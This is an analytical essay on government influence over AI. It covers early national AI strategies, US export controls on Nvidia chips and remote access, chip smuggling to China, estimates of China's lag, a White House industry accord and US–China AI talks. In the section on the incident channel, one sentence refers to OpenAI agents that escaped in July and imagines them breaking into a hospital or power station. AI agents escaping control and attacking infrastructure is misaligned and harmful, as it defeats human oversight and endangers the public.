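Governments influenced AI long before they worried about this race. *How the State Built This AI Moment* (Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm, The New Atlantis, 2023) rejects the common complaint that lawmakers are struggling to catch up with AI. From at least 2017, governments in Canada, France, Germany and elsewhere published strategies to move AI from laboratories into the economy. Britain gave AI companies tax breaks. The European Union presented its draft AI Act as a way to encourage the use of AI, and at first left out general-purpose models, partly because large technology companies lobbied for the omission.

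This shows that governments wanted AI, but is weaker evidence that they caused it. The article gives only one sum, $140 million for seven American research institutes in 2023, which is about 1% of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

A better example of government influence is older public spending, which supported AI research for decades before it was profitable. For example, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with substantial public funding, began backing Geoffrey Hinton and other neural-network researchers in 2004, when most of the field had lost interest. A small grant can matter a great deal when nobody else is funding the work. Public funding may also have held AI back, if Maas is right that it helped to delay neural networks. In both cases governments probably changed AI's timing and form, but without having the chatbots of 2026 or any alternative to them in mind. Their long-run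 influence on AI, like humanity's influence on the earth's climate, is large but mostly unplanned.

### Chips as a chokepoint

The American controls on AI chips are a much more deliberate attempt to change who controls advanced AI. They work because only a few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and both depend on equipment from a few suppliers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. American law also covers many foreign products that contain or depend on American technology, so American officials can forbid a sale from Taiwan to China. Chips are also easier to control than encryption software because they have to be physically shipped.

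The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the first two rounds of export controls aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips, or to make those critical for military advantage. By December 2024 the aims included "delaying China's development of advanced AI", according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The government was therefore trying to influence the timing of AI development as well as control of the technology.

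Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, gives most of the main changes since then:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first thresholds, and to more countries | Tighter |
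| December 2024 | New limits on the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden announces a worldwide licence requirement | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | Trump's administration says it won't enforce that requirement | Looser |
| Late 2025 | Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200, a good but not top chip, in return for 25% of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access to chips, and for shipments to five more countries | Tighter |

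The latest rule closes a large gap in the controls, which until November covered where a chip went but not who used it. A company in Shenzhen could therefore legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Now, anyone who supplies covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, and that centres already over it have 90 days to get a licence.

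A chip's score in these units is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. At 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips would need about 13 months to do 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could still rent small clusters, but it couldn't train a frontier model on one in a reasonable time.

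This new rule is strict as written, but between December 2025 and May 2026 the same administration approved shipping nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies. That is about 1,200 times the number of H100s at which the rule takes effect, although the approved chips vary in power and may not all have been delivered.

The timing of the November rule depended a lot on chance. The rule came out days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his links to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Huang has since returned to his job. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that the Commerce Department, which had been slow to act against Megaspeed, said the rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.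 In Lundblad's terms, the events at Nvidia were weather, and they helped change one of the forcings on AI.

### How Chinese companies still get chips

Smuggling is one way Nvidia chips reach China. *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, an article on the Romanian news site Ziare, reports that American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 over an alleged scheme worth about $2.5 billion. According to the Korean news site iNews24, the Financial Times found that a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed had imported equipment with a declared value of $4.6 billion in a year, and the newspaper's sources said many of the chips ended up in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening, according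 to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

Renting remote access to chips has probably mattered more than the controls' designers expected. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* also reports a social media claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. The claim doesn't establish whether the companies smuggled or rented the chips.

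China is also making its own AI chips. Huawei said in September that its next one would be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Huawei's chips still lag behind Nvidia's, but Beijing seems willing to accept some of that disadvantage. It has reportedly hesitated to let companies buy the H200s that Washington now permits, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), so part of China's chip shortage may be its own choice.

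### The lag, and what it would have been

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but it warned against generalising from that result. The warning is sensible because two models are a small sample, a developer's models can be strong at hacking and weak elsewhere, and a Chinese company may have better models that it hasn't released.

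Neither figure says how much of the lag the controls caused. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of what they could do. Suppose that the computing power behind leading models grows by a factor *g* each year, and that American developers have *k* times as much of it as Chinese ones. If everything else is equal, Chinese developers reach any given level later by

log *k* / log *g* years

With *g* at 4, having half the computing power means a lag of six months, and having a quarter of it means a lag of a year. A seven-month lag corresponds to a computing power ratio of about 2.2. If the November rule cut off all remote access, and Chinese developers lost a quarter of their computing power for training, the lag would grow by about two and a half months under the formula. The lag lasts as long as the ratio does, so its surviving share is 1 while the controls hold and falls below 1 as smugglers or Huawei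 make up the difference.

Other things aren't equal, though. The American government accuses Chinese developers of training their models to imitate American ones. If they do, their models will be closer to the frontier than you'd expect from their chips, and chip controls can't prevent that. The lag is also a poor guide to how many people a developer can serve. Two countries could have equally good models while one has the computing power to run ten times as many copies, which may matter more for economic and military strength than the lag does. So chip controls could change who holds AI capacity even if they hardly affect when models appear.

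Researchers can't easily tell what would have happened without the controls, because they have no earlier period of similar competition for comparison. The first controls came a month before ChatGPT, and Epoch's estimate of the Chinese lag starts in 2023. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to use chips more efficiently and gave Huawei a protected market. Research tends to follow the larger market, so the controls may have sped up the growth of the Chinese chip industry, which could eventually make them useless. Huang made much the same argument when he lobbied for more sales, and it is reasonable despite his obvious interest in it.

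Chinese developers' lag would probably be somewhat shorter without the controls, because they were willing to pay smugglers several times the normal price for chips. No one knows how much shorter. The November rule may produce better evidence, since it should hurt companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad more than those that already use Huawei's. If the renters fall behind the Huawei users during 2027, researchers could estimate the effect of losing access to Nvidia chips.

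The controls are evidence against a strong version of Lundblad's claim. One government, with some help from allies, changed what hundreds of companies could buy for four years. But it could do so only because it had a chokepoint, and it was holding back a rival. It also changed direction twice in that time. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. A rule that each administration rewrites is an unreliable long-term influence on AI, and the factories China builds in response will remain after the rule next changes.

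### The White House accord

Agreements are the obvious way for a government to restrain its own companies without falling behind. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press reported that Trump would appoint someone to supervise the accord (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (*'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

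The accord is less binding on the companies than the EU's AI Act, which comes with fines, and it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Its most useful part may be the auditors, who could make promises between developers easier to believe, much like the evaluators Amodei proposed. That depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. A company that leaves the accord also faces no penalty except embarrassment, which a leader worried about Chinese competitors might accept.

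### The US–China dialogue

Four days earlier, at the end of a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "artificial intelligence".

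The channel could help keep governments from mistaking AI incidents for attacks. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese hospital or power station, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and find technical staff to handle them (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

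In a speech reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established and that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On 16 November his own department helped introduce the new chip rule, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

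Bessent said afterwards that the United States and China had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend an existing promise to many more weapons, though it does not specify which military actions count as major.

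On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled in the following days. The summit brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and the two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

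After ten weeks, the talks had produced a dialogue, a channel without published rules, and a promise that the two sides describe differently. That is quick for diplomacy between rivals, but neither government has yet had to give up anything it wanted, and the United States tightened its chip controls during the talks.

### What a stronger agreement would need

An agreement that changed AI's direction would need a shared interest, a way for each side to check on the other, and few enough parties to keep track of. These conditions hold to different degrees for different agreements:

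| Agreement | Shared interest | Ability to check | Few parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Strong | Partial: victims may notice an attack themselves | Yes |
| Humans in military decisions | Some | Very weak | Two at first, but many countries build such weapons |
| A limit on the pace of frontier AI | Weak | Possible in principle | Yes, for now |

Both governments want to avoid a war that starts with a software accident. Neither gains from the spread of biological and cyber weapons to non-state groups, which Bessent has named as a subject for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Their interests differ on the pace of AI development. The United States might like a limit that let it stay ahead at lower speed, but China would be agreeing to stay behind. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said at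 a panel that VOA covered that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks about cooperation.

The stakes also determine how good the checks must be. Suppose that a state which secretly breaks a limit gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if somebody does, and that the chance of detection is *q*. Cheating doesn't pay if

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, a detection rate just above 50% is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the rate must exceed 90%. A government that thinks AGI would give it permanent dominance will put the gain, *G*, very high, so the belief that makes AI seem a turning point also makes an agreement harder to enforce. A government that thinks of AI as something like electricity needs less reassurance.

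Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Chip controls are creating some of the records they would need. Under the November rule, suppliers are expected to find out who a data centre's customers are, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But the billions of dollars' worth of chips that allegedly slipped into China suggest that nobody yet has a reliable count. Promises about weapons are even harder to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can switch between the two with a software update.

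The condition that AI currently meets best is having few parties. Nearly all frontier developers are in two countries, so an agreement between two governments could cover them. Two governments may not be enough for long. Epoch estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, any capability the two governments fail to restrict within those months could soon be running on computers in dozens of other countries.
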